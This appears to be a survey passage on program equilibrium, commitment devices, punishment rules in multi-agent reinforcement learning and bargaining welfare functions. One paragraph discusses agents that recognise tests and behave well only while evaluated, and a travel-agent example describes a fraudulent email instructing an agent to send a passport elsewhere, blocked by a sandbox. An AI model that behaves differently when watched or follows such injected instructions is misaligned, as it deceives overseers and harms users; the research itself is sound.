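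One repair uses mathematical proof. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that cooperate without having identical code. The best-known, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P is provable, both programs will find a proof and cooperate, so P is true. The programs' proof system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both programs cooperate.

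*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solves an open problem about what happens when a program that defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation meets one that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. The first defects and the second cooperates, so the second gets the worst payoff. The argument uses symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. Since nobody can exploit the first program, it must be the one that defects. An agent that relies on proofs should therefore require proof of cooperation before it cooperates.

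Proofs are hard to obtain outside such small examples. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs could read one another's code, the top three finishers ignored it and played at random.

The other main repair is to run the opponent's program instead of reasoning about it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another, but every layer has a chance ε of ending the chain. If ε is 1%, the chain has 99 simulations on average. Against this program, one that always defects would get 5 in 1% of cases and 1 in the rest,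 an average of 1.04, so cooperating is better. The process resembles tit-for-tat in an imaginary repeated game.

Oesterheld's version has difficulty with three or more players. Each simulated program would have to simulate at least two others, and the number of simulations would quickly become unmanageable. A punisher also needs to know who defected first, and one that looks back only one imaginary round can't distinguish a cheat from an agent that is punishing a cheat. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. The programs can then look back over several imaginary rounds and sustain any outcome that gives every player more than its minimax value. Cooper and colleagues also prove that programs that rely on simulation can't sustain all of those outcomes without shared random numbers.

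### Language models as readers

Most agents trained today are neural networks, and an agent can learn very little from another network's parameters. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore represents each agent's policy as source code. A language model reads the opponent's code, writes a policy in response, and revises it using the payoffs and the results of software tests. The method worked on several small coordination games and a foraging task in a grid world. But these tasks mostly require coordination and offer little reward for cheating, so the results show that a model can adapt to a policy it reads, but not yet that this deters cheating.

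Glass also drops the code. In his game, one player sees a plain-language description of the other player's strategy, then decides whether to split a sum equally or keep it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, applies the descriptions. Of nine strategies, the one that shared only with strategies that would share with it came first. The one that always kept everything came last, because only the strategy that always shares still shared with it.

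A language model can recognise two differently worded strategies as equivalent, which code matching can't do, but it can also misread a cooperative strategy and punish it. In Glass's game, receiving a share raises an agent's payoff by about five times as much as giving one lowers it, so an agent loses far more when others misread it than when it misreads them. Agents in such a setting have good reason to keep their strategies easy to understand, although an agent that intends to cheat has just as much reason to write a description that a model will misread.

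### Agents with something to hide

A principal may have legitimate reasons not to show its agent's code or data. Clifton's 2020 framework assumed that neither agent has private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) relaxes that assumption. In its main example, two countries dispute a territory, and one doesn't know how strong the other's army is. The strong country could prevent a war by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover where it is vulnerable to a surprise attack. It therefore refuses, and war can follow even though both would prefer a settlement.

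DiGiovanni and Clifton add devices that disclose information conditionally. Each device reveals its principal's secrets only to a counterpart whose device has committed to the agreed behaviour, which in this case includes not exploiting the vulnerable point. If a counterpart deviates, the others keep their information from it and hold it to its minimax value. Secrecy is part of the punishment because a deviator that knew the others' secrets might reduce its loss. With these devices, the players can reach any achievable outcome that gives each of them at least what it could get under punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that existing systems were not capable of such transparency and commitment.

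### What the other side must be able to check

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* argues that revealing commitments or source code may be impractical for agents, and that their ways of committing may be incompatible. This objection is stronger against some methods than others.

| Method | What the other side must see or trust |
|---|---|
| Simple penal code | The agent's past moves |
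| Code matching | The exact text of the program |
| Proof | A program simple enough to prove things about |
| Simulation | A program that the other side can run, and that behaves the same in a simulation as in real play |
| Reading by a language model | A readable policy, and a model that interprets it correctly |
| Proof-carrying contract | Nothing about the agent, but the system that executes its actions |

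The four methods that inspect the agent's policy also assume that the agent runs the policy the other side inspected. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes hardware that can help verify this. A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed-off part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. Researchers have broken into such environments by measuring side effects such as timing, so the guarantee is imperfect. It also covers only which program is running, and if that program is a large neural network, the other side may still not know what it will do.

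Duclaux and colleagues prove that these commitment devices depend on inspection. In their terms, a player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always replace its program with one that makes a different move but looks the same to the other side. If both players have them, then, leaving randomised choices aside, programs can sustain only the Nash equilibria of the ordinary one-round game. In the example game, that means mutual defection, just as it would without commitment devices.

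Suppose one company can question the other's agent before the two agents interact but can't look inside it. The theorem implies that an agent that can recognise a test can behave well during it and do as it likes afterwards. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing deters this only if the agent can't tell the real situation from a test. They link the problem to evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI systems to notice that someone is evaluating them.

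*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a way to enforce an agreement without inspecting the agent. The parties write the agreement in a formal language, and the agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock. Before each tool call, the agent must supply a machine-checkable proof that the action complies with the agreement, and the Airlock runs the action only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy, though the agent may have to search hard to find one.

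In one example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent. The contract limits spending to €2,000, requires any hotel to be rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows the agent to send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no qualifying rating, so no valid proof exists and the booking doesn't go through. The agent then receives a fraudulent email with instructions to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks that too. The agency receives a €300 deposit once its agent proves that the work is complete. If the visa is refused or the deadline passes, the family gets the deposit back.

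Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold for every agent, including a malicious one. The parties must still trust the Airlock, its proof checker and the descriptions of what each tool does, and they must have written down what they really want. At the charging depot, such a contract could require each agent to prove that a booking falls within its agreed hours. Neither agent could then defect through the booking system, so neither would need to make threats. However, the paper works out only the case of one agent under one contract, and the depot would need to bind two agents. A contract also can't prevent harm that an agent does without using the contract's tools.

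### Commitment and extortion

Whatever makes a threat to punish cheating believable can also make a threat to punish disobedience believable. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues covers every outcome above the minimax values, however lopsided. In the example game, the row agent could submit a program that plays D if the other program always plays C, and plays A otherwise. The column agent's best reply is to always play C, which gives it 0 and the row agent 5, since any other reply gets it at most −2. This works in a single round, and the column agent doesn't have to be patient.

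Penal codes don't prevent extortion either. Suppose the arrangement is that the row agent plays D and the column agent plays C, and any refusal leads to one round of mutual attack before they return to it. The column agent gains 1 by refusing and loses 3δ in the next round, and its gain and loss are the same if it refuses to take part in the punishment. The row agent has even more reason to take part, because it earns 5 a round once the arrangement resumes. The code is subgame perfect if δ is at least 1/3, the same threshold at which the one-round attack sustains fair cooperation. Testing whether a threat is credible therefore doesn't show whether it is being used to protect an agreement or to extort one.

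The target can make commitments too. If the column agent has visibly committed never to give in, the row agent's program earns it −1 at best, and the row agent would do better to submit a different one. But this defence works only if the row agent has not already committed, so both sides have a reason to commit first. Proposals such as *Boomerang* would require a delay before any commitment becomes binding.

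Agents can also use commitment to give up threats. Schlegel and Sun observe that an agent that provably forgets past offers can't sustain threats that depend on its reputation. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a form of disarmament in which players take turns giving up options, each checking that the other has done so before giving up more. This process can't always succeed, and deciding whether it can is NP-hard in general. An agent that expects to profit from extortion also has little reason to take part.

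If the two companies at the depot made jamming impossible, say by limiting how many bookings an agent can submit, neither agent could hold the other below 1 a round. Agents that can only react to past moves could then no longer sustain cooperation if their δ is between 1/3 and 1/2. This wouldn't affect cooperation between agents that can reliably read each other's code, because the threat to defect is enough to sustain it.

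## Detecting defection and responding in proportion

An agent with a believable threat still has to judge when to carry it out. In Clifton's framework, it uses a switching rule, which should detect every defection without false positives.

The moves in the example game are labelled, so an agent that sees a D knows its counterpart has defected, but most tasks have no such labels. If one company's agent at the charging depot shifts a booking by ten minutes, it may be taking time that belongs to the other company or just making room for a late van. Since about 2017, researchers have built agents that have to make such judgements. Most were built with *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn it more reward. The agents use three kinds of evidence to detect defection.

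| Evidence | When the agent starts to punish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The counterpart's actions | They have gained the counterpart more than a set amount | The agent must estimate what each action is worth to the counterpart |
| The agent's own rewards | They fall below what cooperation should bring | Bad luck can look like defection |
| A statistical test on past actions | They no longer fit a cooperative policy | The test needs a long record, and a cheat may learn to pass it |

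### Why designers build the rule in

Agents without memory can't learn conditional cooperation by trial and error. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that a policy ignoring the past can sustain only mutual defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while one bit of memory is enough for grim trigger or tit-for-tat.

Even agents with memory often fail to learn to cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of agents that could see both players' last moves, in games that lasted 20 rounds on average. The agents could have played tit-for-tat or grim trigger, and people learn to cooperate under similar conditions. Yet the agents cooperated reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation the better move whatever the other side did, which removed the dilemma. There are exceptions, such as the learned punishments that Sivachandran and Paleja look for in colluding agents.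 But designers who want cooperation have usually trained the cooperative and punishing policies separately and written the rule for switching between them by hand.

### Adding up the counterpart's gains

Lerer and Peysakhovich's own agent, *approximate Markov tit-for-tat*, dates from 2017. It first trains against a copy of itself under two reward schemes. In selfish training, each copy receives its own reward. In cooperative training, each receives the sum of both. The results are a selfish policy, which later serves as the punishment, and a cooperative policy. When the agent meets a real counterpart, it begins with the cooperative policy and repeats these steps:

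1. It compares the counterpart's action with the one the cooperative policy would have chosen.
2. If they differ, it simulates the game many times from each of the two actions, with both sides cooperating afterwards. The difference in the counterpart's average reward is the counterpart's gain, g.
3. It adds g to a running debit W, and keeps cooperating unless W exceeds a threshold T.
4. Once W exceeds T, it runs more simulations to find a punishment length k, such that k steps of selfish play would cost the counterpart more than α × W, where α is a multiplier above 1. It plays selfishly for k steps, sets W back to zero and returns to cooperation.

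In the example game, the counterpart gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection. With T = 1 and α = 1.5, a single defection brings W to 2. The punishment must then reduce the counterpart's payoff by more than 3, which takes two rounds if later rounds count in full. With T = 3, the agent lets the first defection pass, but the second raises W to 4 and leads to four rounds of punishment. A higher T allows for more error in the agent's estimates but lets some cheating go unpunished. A higher α increases the losses from both cheating and false alarms.

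Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in a game called Coins, in which two players move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear. A player gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Both do best if each collects only its own colour. The table gives average scores per game, and its last column shows how much more a partner earns by always cooperating than by playing selfishly.

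| Strategy | Score against itself | Score against a selfish player | Partner's incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −56 | −41 |
| Selfish | 2 | 2 | −58 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −14 | +33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 2 | −59 |

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat was the only strategy that made cooperation worthwhile for its partner, and it lost little of the benefit of cooperation when playing against itself. It lost points to selfish players, who cheated again each time it returned to cooperation after a punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each punishment to limit these losses.

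Grim trigger failed in this experiment because it switched permanently to selfish play as soon as its partner did anything that its own cooperative policy would not have done. There are often several equally short routes to a coin, and two agents that both learned to cooperate may take different ones. A partner that always cooperated ended up with −56 points against grim trigger, while a selfish one got 3. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat doesn't punish a different route to the same coin, because the change gains the partner nothing and g is about zero. The comparison is therefore strong evidence for judging actions by their value, but weak evidence against permanent punishment, since Lerer and Peysakhovich didn't try grim trigger with the value-based test.

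They also let a selfish agent learn from scratch against a fixed partner in Coins. When the partner always cooperated, the agent learned to exploit it. When the partner was selfish, the agent became selfish too, though more slowly, because the partner left it few coins to learn from. The agent learned to cooperate only against approximate Markov tit-for-tat, and both then earned more. This is better evidence of deterrence than the tournament scores, because the agent was free to look for ways to cheat. They couldn't repeat the experiment in a second game, a version of Pong, because the learning algorithm was unstable when it weighted later rewards heavily enough for the punishment to matter.

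### Watching one's own rewards

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat needs to see its counterpart's actions and simulate their consequences. The same two researchers also designed an agent that needs neither. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017), the agent cooperates as long as its own average reward stays above the threshold

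(1 − s) × r(C, C) + s × r(C, D),

where r(C, C) is what it earns per step when both sides cooperate, r(C, D) is what it earns when it cooperates and the other side defects, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how lenient it is. Below the threshold, it plays selfishly.

In a game called Fishery, two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. A young fish is worth 1 point to the agent that catches it, but if left alone, it swims across and matures into one worth 3 points to the other agent. An agent that catches few mature fish can infer that its counterpart may be taking the young ones. Agents that used their catch to decide whether to cooperate kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from exploiting them fully.

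Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that, in the long run, a counterpart that always cooperates receives the full cooperative payoff, and one that pushes the agent's average below the threshold earns no more than it would from mutual defection. But a counterpart can still cheat a little without being punished if it keeps the agent's average just above the threshold. With s = 0.05, the threshold in the example game is 2.85, so a counterpart can defect in slightly less than one round in 20 and average almost 3.1 instead of 3.

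An average also lets a counterpart build up credit. After 1,000 rounds of cooperation, it could defect 52 times in a row before the agent's average fell to 2.85. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat would respond much sooner, because cooperative moves don't reduce the counterpart's debit.

Returning to cooperation can also be hard. Once the agent in the example game starts to punish, mutual defection earns it only 1 per round, which lowers its average further. The average can rise again only if the counterpart cooperates while the agent defects. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that a partner can speed up the return to cooperation by giving the agent extra reward, which they call "giving flowers to apologize".

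The two rules did about equally well in Peysakhovich and Lerer's version of Pong, where a player that scores gets 1 point and the other loses 2. Partners gained 3.3 points by cooperating with the agent that monitored its own rewards and 2.6 by cooperating with approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Peysakhovich and Lerer then randomised the losses, so that whenever a player scored, the other had a 10% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise lost nothing. The average loss was the same, but in games of 1,000 steps, the partner's incentive to cooperate with the reward-monitoring agent fell to −5.7, so the partner did better by defecting. With approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the incentive was 2.5.

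The reward-based rule is therefore best suited to long interactions where rewards are steady and the counterpart is hard to observe. At the depot, an agent that used it might punish the other company for a power cut. An agent that judged bookings by their expected effects wouldn't, but it would need to know far more about the other company.

### Testing a counterpart that is still learning

Both of these agents finish their training before they meet a counterpart. If agents keep learning after deployment, their policies change, and they sometimes try odd actions just to find out what happens. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, therefore treat the choice of a learning algorithm as a move in a larger game between the principals. Each principal submits an algorithm, and its payoff is the average reward the algorithm earns. A *learning equilibrium*, an idea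 that Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced in 2003, is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. Algorithms σ₁ and σ₂ form one if

V₁(σ₁′, σ₂) ≤ V₁(σ₁, σ₂) for every alternative σ₁′, and the same holds for principal 2.

In equilibrium, neither principal could do better by deploying a different learner. Clifton and Riché also want the equilibrium to maximise an agreed welfare function, and they designed *learning tit-for-tat* to come close to this.

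The agent trains two networks as it plays. One learns a cooperative policy from the sum of both agents' rewards. The other learns a punishment policy from the negative of the counterpart's reward, which makes it a trained version of Clifton's minimax punishment. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, one of the two test games, defecting is the most harmful move, so tests in that game provide evidence about detection but not about the effects of an attack harsher than defection.

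To detect defection, the agent fits two models to its counterpart's recent actions. One assumes that the counterpart is learning to cooperate but still explores at random to some unknown degree. The other is a flexible network that can imitate any behaviour. At the end of each 20-step episode, the agent resamples the data many times and compares how well the models fit. It concludes that the counterpart is defecting if the flexible model fits better in more than a fraction q of the resamples. The agent needs strong evidence to punish when q = 0.95, but only weak evidence when q = 0.55.

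The punishment lasts one episode, during which the agent broadcasts that it is punishing. A counterpart of the same kind then neither retaliates nor counts the harm as evidence of defection. Without this signal, each side could take the other's punishment for a new offence. The signal has to be honest, because a learning tit-for-tat agent doesn't punish while its counterpart claims to be punishing it. A cheat could avoid punishment by making that claim all the time, but Clifton and Riché don't test this case.

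The experiments include an exploiter that simulates the agent's statistical test and defects whenever it expects to go undetected. Learning tit-for-tat eventually reached full cooperation with itself and with the exploiter. Against a simple selfish learner, it kept punishing, which greatly reduced its own payoff.

Choosing q involves a trade-off. Clifton and Riché measured it over 4,000 steps of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each side −1 per step and mutual defection gives each −2. The table shows some of their results, with the learning tit-for-tat agent's payoff first in each cell.

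| Agent's q | Against an agent with the same q | Against an exploiter that assumes q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| 0.75 | −1.13, −1.10 | −1.21, −1.35 |
| 0.95 | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

The most sensitive test punished the exploiter severely but lowered the payoffs of two honest agents. The most cautious test worked better between honest agents but let the exploiter cheat profitably. If one principal chooses only its agent's sensitivity and the other may also deploy an exploiter, both randomise in equilibrium. The first principal uses q = 0.95 with probability 0.88 and q = 0.55 otherwise. The second deploys an honest but sensitive agent with probability 0.88 and an exploiter otherwise. Their expected payoffs are −1.23 and −1.08, much closer to full cooperation than to mutual defection.

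These figures come from ten runs per pairing, with standard errors of up to 0.1, so the exact mixture is uncertain. The losses came early, and by the last ten episodes every pairing had reached payoffs within 0.03 of −1. The danger is greatest when agents have just met, which matters if an agent can do a lot of damage in a short time.

Jacq and colleagues deal with exploration more simply. Their agents share a random seed, so each can predict when the others will explore, and they treat an odd action at any other time as defection. Jacq and colleagues prove that their algorithm is a learning equilibrium in repeated symmetric games, which Clifton and Riché don't prove for theirs. But two companies with separately built agents would first have to agree on the seed, and the proof doesn't cover several agents defecting together.

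One of Jacq and colleagues' experiments includes a move much like Attack. Three agents receive a cake, and each can share it, rob it or poison it. If all three share, each gets a third. A lone robber gets 0.5 if the other two share and −0.5 if they both poison the cake. The poisoners get nothing. When two agents used Jacq and colleagues' algorithm, a selfish third agent learned to share.

A statistical test is also necessary when the agreement calls for random moves, because players can't identify a deviation from a single move. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) gives a general theory for this case. The players agree on how often each will make each move, test one another's actions against those frequencies as the game goes on, and punish when the test detects a deviation. Under mild conditions on the test, a version of the folk theorem then holds even though the players can't monitor one another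 perfectly.

### Giving agents a punishing move

Other researchers add a punishing move to the game and let the agents learn when to use it, instead of writing a switching rule. But punishing usually lowers the punisher's own payoff, so a selfish learner may stop doing it.

Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien (2021), in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, remove this obstacle by giving the punisher the reward that the punished agent loses. In their experiments, each agent chooses its own move and names a move to penalise. If its partner makes that move, the penalty is taken from the partner's reward and added to the agent's. In a game where agents can contribute to a shared fund, more than 90% of the agents learned to cooperate, even in groups of 128. Without penalties, cooperation was low and unstable.

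Rewarding punishers also led some agents to punish cooperators. In groups of 64, about 50 agents contributed and penalised those who didn't, about ten contributed but penalised other contributors, and around four didn't contribute and penalised those who did. Once nearly everyone cooperates, there are few defectors left to penalise and many cooperators, so some agents benefit from penalising cooperators.

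Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, studied punishment by an agent's own partner and by bystanders in groups of five learners. An agent that punished a defector lost 3 points in one version and gained 2 in another, while an agent that punished a cooperator lost 10. Bystander punishment led to more cooperation than partner punishment, and combining the two produced the most cooperation in the shortest time. Yet the groups with only partner punishment earned the most in total, because punishment uses up some of the gains from cooperation. A designer who looks only at cooperation rates could therefore choose a system that leaves the principals worse off.

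### Scaling the punishment to the offence

If every defection brings the same punishment, an agent that has decided to cheat has no reason to cheat only a little. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat avoids this by basing the length of the punishment on the counterpart's gain. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, instead vary how cooperatively the agent responds, by mixing a cooperative and a selfish policy in any proportion. A neural network, trained on examples of more and less cooperative play, estimates how cooperative the counterpart is, and the agent plays slightly more cooperatively than that. Two such agents can therefore work their way back to cooperation after a period of defection.

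*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation*, a method from Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), takes into account both how severe a defection is and whether punishment is working. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's possible actions would do it the most harm. The network spreads its probability over the actions, with more on the more harmful ones. An action counts as a defection if its probability is above 1/n, where n is the number of possible actions. The severity of the punishment is then

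w = (probability of the action taken) / (probability of the most harmful action).

The punished agent loses w times a fixed fine, and the punisher pays w times a fixed cost. Whether the agent punishes at all depends on its record with that counterpart. It divides the past into periods and punishes with probability

p = 1 − (share of past periods in which punishment failed to reduce defection).

Tang and colleagues checked the severity formula in a game where players could contribute all, some or none of their money to a common pool. The weight was 1 for contributing nothing, 0.79 for a tenth, 0.70 for a fifth and 0 for everything, so even a small contribution noticeably lowered the punishment.

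They then compared the method with seven others in four larger games, with two to twelve agents. Four were general learning methods to which they added a punishing move, and the other three, including the one by Schmid and colleagues, were designed for punishment. In each game, adaptive punishment either gave the highest total reward or reached a high one fastest. Its closest rival in the first three games, a method in which agents learn to share rewards, did worse than ordinary independent learners in the twelve-agent game.

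Tang and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered. The table shows the total reward in each case.

| Version | Coins | Clearing snow | Hunting stags | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439 |
| Untrained defection detector | 0.01 | 31.8 | 0.01 | 61 |
| Always punishes a detected defection | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 439 |

Nearly all the benefit came from detecting defection correctly. Adjusting the probability of punishment made almost no difference when all agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting, but it reduced losses against opponents that defected regardless of what happened to them.

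Punishing less often when punishment fails creates a weakness. Suppose a counterpart defects at a constant rate from the start. The method treats the first period as a success by default, but punishment fails in every period after that. After ten periods, p has fallen to 0.1, and the agent lets nine defections in ten go unpunished. A counterpart that knew this could keep defecting until the agent rarely punished it. Tang and colleagues tested fixed opponents and ordinary learners, but none designed to do this.

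The fines also make deterrence easier than it would be in practice. In Coins, taking a coin of the wrong colour gains an agent 1 point, and the maximum fine is 1.1. The designers chose fines to offset the gain from defecting, so they had to know how large it was. The experiments also in effect assume a commitment to punish, because a formula determines when an agent punishes and the agent can't choose to avoid the loss that punishing brings.

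The detector also measures harm to the punisher rather than departure from an agreement. The two mostly coincide in these games, but they might not at the depot. If the companies had agreed that the other side's refrigerated vans should charge first on hot days, the agent could still count those bookings as defections, because they would delay its own vans.

### What these agents have to know

Most of these methods assume that each agent knows what its counterpart values. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat needs the counterpart's rewards to calculate how much the counterpart gains, and learning tit-for-tat needs them to train both of its policies. Even the agent that watches only its own rewards during play learned its cooperative policy from the sum of both agents' rewards. Clifton and Riché call known rewards perhaps their most restrictive assumption, because a principal could misstate what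 it values to obtain a more favourable cooperative policy.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, do without the counterpart's rewards. Their agent learns to predict how the counterpart will respond to each of its actions, then estimates the counterpart's payoff by asking what it would earn itself if the positions were reversed. Let Q be the agent's estimate of its own future reward and Q′ the same estimate with the positions reversed. The agent trains its two policies on

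cooperative: Q + a × Q′

punishing: Q − b × Q′

where a and b set how much weight it gives to the counterpart. Unlike approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the agent punishes with a policy that aims to do harm, though not regardless of the cost to itself.

To decide when to punish, the agent keeps a running total of how far the counterpart falls short of cooperation. The total can't drop below zero, so a counterpart can't use a long record of cooperation to offset later defection, as it could if the agent used an average. Morri and colleagues report that one such agent could get ordinary selfish learners to cooperate in games where they would otherwise have defected, even when both sides were still learning. The method requires both agents to have the same possible actions and the same kind of incentives, although their payoffs can differ in size, so it might suit two delivery companies but wouldn't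 suit a delivery company and a depot owner.

Most of the agents with a built-in switching rule are also limited to two players. In a two-player game, an agent that suffers a defection knows who defected and can punish that player. In a larger group, any of the others might have caused the loss, and a punishment such as returning to selfish play also hurts players who did not defect.

Finally, the agents need the same idea of cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that any two cooperative policies work well together and divide the total reward in the same way. Designers can train their agent for a welfare function other than the sum of rewards, but the assumption remains. Suppose one company's agent has learned to split the busy morning hours equally, while the other's has learned to give them to whichever company has more vans waiting. Each agent could follow its own cooperative policy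 perfectly and still record a growing debit against the other.

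## Agreeing on what counts as cooperation

A punishing agent needs a standard to enforce, and two well-meaning designers may choose different ones. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a *norm* as a combination of cooperative policies, a switching rule and a punishment policy.

In the three-move example game, mutual cooperation is best by every common measure of joint welfare, so designers have no reason to disagree. They still have to specify a measure because, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out, a designer who asks only for an equilibrium has in effect chosen mutual defection in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

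### A game with two fair outcomes

Suppose the depot has two possible booking schedules, B and S, and each company's agent picks one every day. If the agents pick different schedules, their bookings clash and nobody charges any vans. Schedule B makes better use of the depot, but most of the benefit goes to the row company.

| | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

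This is an asymmetric version of *Bach or Stravinsky*, also known as Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. The agents only have to agree on a schedule. An agent that departs from an agreed schedule gets 0, so neither can gain by cheating, and both schedules are Nash equilibria. Both are also *Pareto-optimal*, meaning no other outcome gives one company more without giving the other less. Stastny and colleagues call a game a *bargaining problem* if it has several Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria and the principals prefer different ones.

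More complicated games can have the same problem. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a benchmark for language models based on the board game Diplomacy, includes a proof for a small board on which two players border the same neutral province. Either player can take the province in a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, and each prefers the equilibrium in which it does.

The two companies could also toss a coin each morning to choose the schedule, which would give them 3 and 1.5 on average. Whether they should depends on the welfare function. In the table below, V₁ and V₂ are the companies' average payoffs, and d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs at the disagreement point, both 0 here. V₁* and V₂* are the highest payoffs each company could get, 4 and 2.

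| Welfare function | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Maximise V₁ + V₂ | Always B: 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | Maximise the smaller of V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂ | Always S: 2, 2 |
| Nash | Maximise (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂) | Fair coin: 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Among Pareto-optimal outcomes, make (V₁ − d₁) / (V₁* − d₁) equal to (V₂ − d₂) / (V₂* − d₂) | Fair coin: 3, 1.5 |

Schedule B has the higher total payoff, 5 against 4, and S has the higher minimum payoff, 2 against 1. The Nash product is 4 for either schedule and 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 for a coin flip between them, which is the highest of any mixture. The coin flip also gives each company three quarters of its highest payoff, as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule requires. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) describes an equal-loss rule, under which both parties fall short of their highest payoffs by the same amount. This rule would use B on two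 days out of three, for payoffs of 3.33 and 1.33.

Welfare functions do rule out some demands. If the two equilibria had payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), the column company would prefer the second, but Stastny and colleagues argue that no impartial welfare function would rank it higher. In a symmetric game with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), tossing a fair coin to choose between the equilibria gives each side an expected payoff of 2.5, and no other option scores higher on any of the four measures in the table. Reasonable principals are therefore most likely to disagree when the game is asymmetric.

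### Where the disagreement point enters

Three of the four functions measure gains from the disagreement point, so changing that point can change the agreement. Suppose the row company finds another charger that would be worth 1 to it on any day without an agreement, while the two schedules and their payoffs stay the same. The table shows how often the companies should use B.

| Welfare function | Disagreement point 0, 0 | Disagreement point 1, 0 |
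|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100% | 100% |
| Nash | 50% | 75% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 50% | 57% |
| Egalitarian | 0% | 33% |

Two designers who agree on the function may still estimate the disagreement point differently. Clifton suggested using the payoff each agent can guarantee itself. In the original game, the row company's agent can guarantee 1.33 by randomising, and the column company's agent can guarantee 0.67. With those figures, the egalitarian function would assign B to two days in nine instead of none. An agent can also use threats to try to shift the disagreement point in its favour.

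The utilitarian sum doesn't depend on the disagreement point. If the column company could get 1.5 without an agreement, B would still have the higher sum, but the company would do better to refuse B. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives this as the reason the sum doesn't usually count as a solution to a bargaining problem.

### What speaks for each function

The utilitarian function gives the highest total payoff from the depot. It suits companies that can compensate each other, or that meet in enough different situations for the advantages to even out. But it requires a common unit for payoffs. If the column company tripled its reported payoffs, the outcomes would become 4, 3 for B and 2, 6 for S, and S would have the higher sum. The egalitarian function also requires a common unit, and its recommendation would change from never using B to using it four days in five. The Nash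 and Kalai-Smorodinsky results would stay the same, so an agent can't gain under either by exaggerating the scale of its payoffs. It could still gain by overstating what it would get without an agreement.

John Nash showed in 1950 that his bargaining solution is the only one that meets four conditions. Its result must be Pareto-optimal, treat the parties alike, not depend on the scale of their payoffs, and not change when an unchosen option is removed. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* adds an argument from self-interest. When two bargainers take turns making offers, their agreement approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient.

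The Kalai-Smorodinsky function replaces the last of Nash's conditions with a different kind of fairness. Suppose schedule S improves, so that its payoffs are 2, 4 instead of 2, 2. Under the Nash function, the row company's payoff falls from 3 to 2.33. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, it falls only to 2.8, while the column company's rises from 1.5 to 2.8. Under the egalitarian function, both companies' payoffs rise from 2 to 2.8. Stastny and colleagues list Kalai-Smorodinsky among the functions under which an improvement never makes anyone worse off, but the row company's loss here is a counterexample. Kalai-Smorodinsky guarantees only that a party doesn't lose when its own prospects improve and the other party's highest payoff stays the same.

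### Agents trained apart

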